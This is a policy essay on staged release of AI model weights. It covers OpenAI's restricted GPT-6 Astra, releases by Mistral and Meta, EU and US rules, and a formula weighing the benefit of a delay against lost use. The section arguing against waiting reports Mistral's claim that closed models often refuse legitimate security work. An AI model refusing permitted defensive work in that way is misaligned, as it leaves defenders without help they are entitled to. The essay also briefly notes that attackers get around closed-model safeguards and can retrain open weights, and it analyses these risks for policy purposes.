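OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of how leading companies now handle a model they consider dangerous. In September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It first gave access to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days, according to *GPT-6 Astra*. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen some of the restrictions through its Daybreak programme.

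OpenAI can thus offer the public almost everything Astra can do and still restrict its hacking. Nobody has a reliable way to do this with released weights, so a developer that is happy with a model's coding but worried about its hacking has to publish both or neither. The restriction on Astra isn't perfect, though. In its defence of open weights, Mistral noted that attackers increasingly get around the safeguards of closed models.

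| Release | Weaker weights out while a stronger version existed? | Risk as the stated reason? | Interval used to study harm? | Full publication intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | No, an API preview came first | Partly, along with unfinished training | Yes, for 23 days | Yes, by the end of the month |
| Muse Glimmer, then Muse Spark Open | Yes | Apparently not for the wait | Partly, through tests before release | Yes for Muse Spark, but not for Wonder |
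| GPT-6 Astra | No | Yes | Yes, with selected testers | No |

Mistral comes close to passing three of the four tests. Its approach is most like Stability AI's with Stable Diffusion, though Mistral had more time to test and released within two days of its own schedule. Meta passes the test that Mistral fails, but its reasons for waiting are less clear.

If the UK institute's estimate holds for Astra, somebody will publish weights with comparable cyber ability between January and April 2027. OpenAI's restrictions will then do much less to keep that ability from attackers. OpenAI is in effect managing the early stages of a staged release, but another company will decide when weights with that ability become public.

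### Rules and proposals

The European Union comes closest to writing staged release into policy. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists staged access to the model as one example of how developers can reduce severe risks. A developer can limit an API to vetted users, widen access as it monitors what happens, or "initially" not make the model's parameters available for download. The word "initially" allows a developer to publish the weights later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

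The code lists staged release of weights as one of several possible measures but does not require it. A company that never publishes weights can satisfy the same point with a restricted API. Signing the code is also voluntary. Mistral signed, but Meta, one of the companies most likely to publish a large open model, refused.

The EU's AI Act itself binds both companies. It exempts open-source models from some duties, but not those that pose what it calls systemic risk. Constantin points out that the exemption therefore doesn't cover frontier models. A developer can't avoid the stricter duties by making such a model open source, so it has to assess the risks anyway, which makes a delay for testing a little less burdensome.

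The US government has been more inclined to encourage open weights. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended monitoring the risks. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) treated the choice between open and closed release as essentially the developer's and called for leading American open models. Officials who want American models to replace Chinese ones are unlikely to favor a four-month delay.

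A 2021 proposal was to let a neutral staged release board decide the timing of releases. The board could reduce the kind of suspicion that OpenAI faced in 2019, because its members would not get credit for the breakthrough they were warning about. It could also apply the same standard to competing developers. In the game between developers A and B, if both promised to follow the board's decision, each would have much less to guess about the other.

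But a board would be useful only if most developers with equivalent models, including those in China, accepted its decisions. It would also have to work fast. If it took two months to understand a model and agree on a schedule, half of a four-month window would be gone.

Some outsiders already do part of a board's work. State authorities tested Large 4, and METR and others reviewed OpenAI's plans for testing gpt-oss, but these outsiders could only inform the developers' decisions. Persuading a company to let outsiders delay its product would be harder.

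### The case for waiting

The strongest new reason to wait is that companies can repair security flaws before attackers get the model. In the earlier decision model, staging helped only if it revealed a danger that persuaded the developer to withhold the full model. Waiting can therefore reduce the risk of hacking in a way the earlier model left out, even if the developer learns nothing and publishes on schedule.

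Let $s$ be the share of the harm that defenders can prevent in this way. The advantage of staging over publishing at once becomes

$$pq(H-V)+p(1-q)sH-c.$$

The new middle term covers a dangerous model that the stages fail to expose. With the same invented numbers as before, and $s$ at 0.3, the advantage rises from 1.25 to 2. If the stages reveal nothing at all, so that $q$ is zero, it is still

$$0.05\times0.3\times100-1=0.5.$$

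Such a wait would be worthwhile only if defenders prevented at least a fifth of the harm. They would also need to finish before somebody else published an equivalent model. If being beaten to publication would make the whole wait useless, the chance of that happening has to be below one third.

This argument supports a different kind of staging from GPT-2's. A weaker model doesn't help defenders much if it can't find the flaws that the strong one can. Defenders need early access to the strong model, so each stage would give more people access to that model instead of releasing a larger one.

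Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its policy on severe risks, allows for something like staged release. If a model reaches Meta's threshold for abilities useful to both attackers and defenders, the company will consider ways to give better access to defenders, such as major software providers and widely used open-source projects. The policy also distinguishes limited deployment to vetted outsiders from open release, so Meta could deploy a model to vetted outsiders before releasing it openly. The first version of the policy, from February 2025, listed staged release "to prepare the external ecosystem" as an example of a safety measure.

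A developer also has good reason to be careful with the last step, because nobody can recall published weights. This matters more under the April 2026 version of Meta's policy, which changed the measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and requires the mitigations to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A company can attempt that for a hosted model with refusals, monitoring and checks on who is using it, but the only safeguard it can build into published weights is the model's own behaviour, which other people can change by retraining it.

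Meta recognises this problem. For open weights, it assumes that attackers can train the model further, and it trains the model on dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do. But in its example of an acceptable result in biology, the model refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on one test, and 40% of the time under each typical attack. After OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, any such figure seems unlikely to hold once attackers have the weights. If Meta applied its assumption about attackers strictly, it would have to withhold the weights of any high-risk model until someone invented better safeguards.

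### The case against waiting

A delay would also hold back defenders. Mistral argued that closed models often refuse legitimate security work, and that a company could lose access to one during an attack. Defending software often starts with proving that a flaw is real, and a hosted model may treat that as hacking. If a developer gives only large, well-known companies early access, smaller organisations have to wait as long as attackers do.

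Those organisations can also use another model. In August 2026 Mistral began offering customers models from other companies, starting with GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Cybernews. If Mistral withheld its own model for several months, its customers might be satisfied with another company's model that Mistral had sold them in the meantime.

The earlier formula for lost demand gives a rough estimate of how much use a model loses to a delay. If interest halves every six months, a 23-day delay loses about 8% of the use the model would have had, and a four-month delay about 37%. A preview reduces the loss because people can start using the model and paying for it before the weights come out. Selling access therefore reduced what Mistral lost by waiting a short time, although it had discouraged OpenAI from publishing GPT-3.

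A long wait would still be awkward for Mistral. The company sells customers control over their AI, so it could hardly require them to use its servers for half a year. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed American AI executives' warnings about a threat to humanity as self-serving, according to Cybernews. He would find it difficult to announce that his own model was too dangerous to publish.

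Leaked weights could end a staged release early, and a model's size now does less to limit who could run them. Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT needed 16 data-centre processors. Muse Spark Open has more than four times as many parameters, but Meta reports that it runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 816 gigabytes. It runs at a tolerable speed because it uses only 42 billion parameters for each piece of text. Two such computers are expensive, but many more people could afford them than could have run OPT. A developer can avoid the risk of testers leaking the weights by giving them access only through an API, as long as they don't need to examine the model's internals.

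Better tests before release may also mean that staging adds little, as with gpt-oss. Most new models are only slightly better than those already available, so there is no sudden jump in capability for staging to make more gradual.

But the tests have become harder to interpret as models have improved. Under Meta's policy, a model counts as moderate risk or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and holds the deployment until it has finished harder tests, such as breaking into a realistic network without setting off an alarm.

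Meta mentions Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions, as a source of simple challenges. Mistral reported that Large 4 solved 93% of them. Mistral may have counted attempts differently, but a similar result at Meta would almost certainly trigger the harder tests. Simple challenges can therefore probably no longer rule out a danger for the best open models, and the remaining tests require more judgement. Staged release is most useful when developers can't be sure of their tests, and this seems to be true of hacking tests in late 2026.

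Outsiders also need time to check the tests that developers run. Meta published a model card with Muse Spark Open but said the full evaluation report would follow "soon". Publishing the report even a short time before the weights would let someone find a mistake while Meta could still act on it.

### Signs of a return

The clearest sign of a return to staged release would be a leading developer releasing the weights of a small version of a new model, naming a danger in the larger version, and stating the conditions for releasing that one too. Meta could do this with Muse Spark 1.3 or Wonder. If it releases the weights of either without giving a safety reason for the wait, it will only be continuing its habit of releasing the weights of older models.

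A return to staged release would be more convincing if a developer changed its plans because of something it found. Mistral's two-day delay was too short to count as evidence, particularly as the company was still training the model. A delay of several months after a warning from government testers would be stronger evidence, especially if the developer published the finding and withheld the weights despite customers' complaints.

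A single company could stage a release once and then give up when a rival published its weights. Staged release would be more likely to last if competitors also waited, as Hugging Face and AI21 Labs did for GPT-2. An agreement that included DeepSeek, Xiaomi or Z.ai would matter more than another promise from an American company that rarely publishes its best weights.

Governments could also change the incentives. The EU's AI Office might ask developers that publish large models why they didn't withhold the weights at first, or a government might make early access for defenders a condition of release. A serious attack traced to an open model would make either step more likely, but it might also lead governments to ban open weights altogether, which would rule out staged release too.
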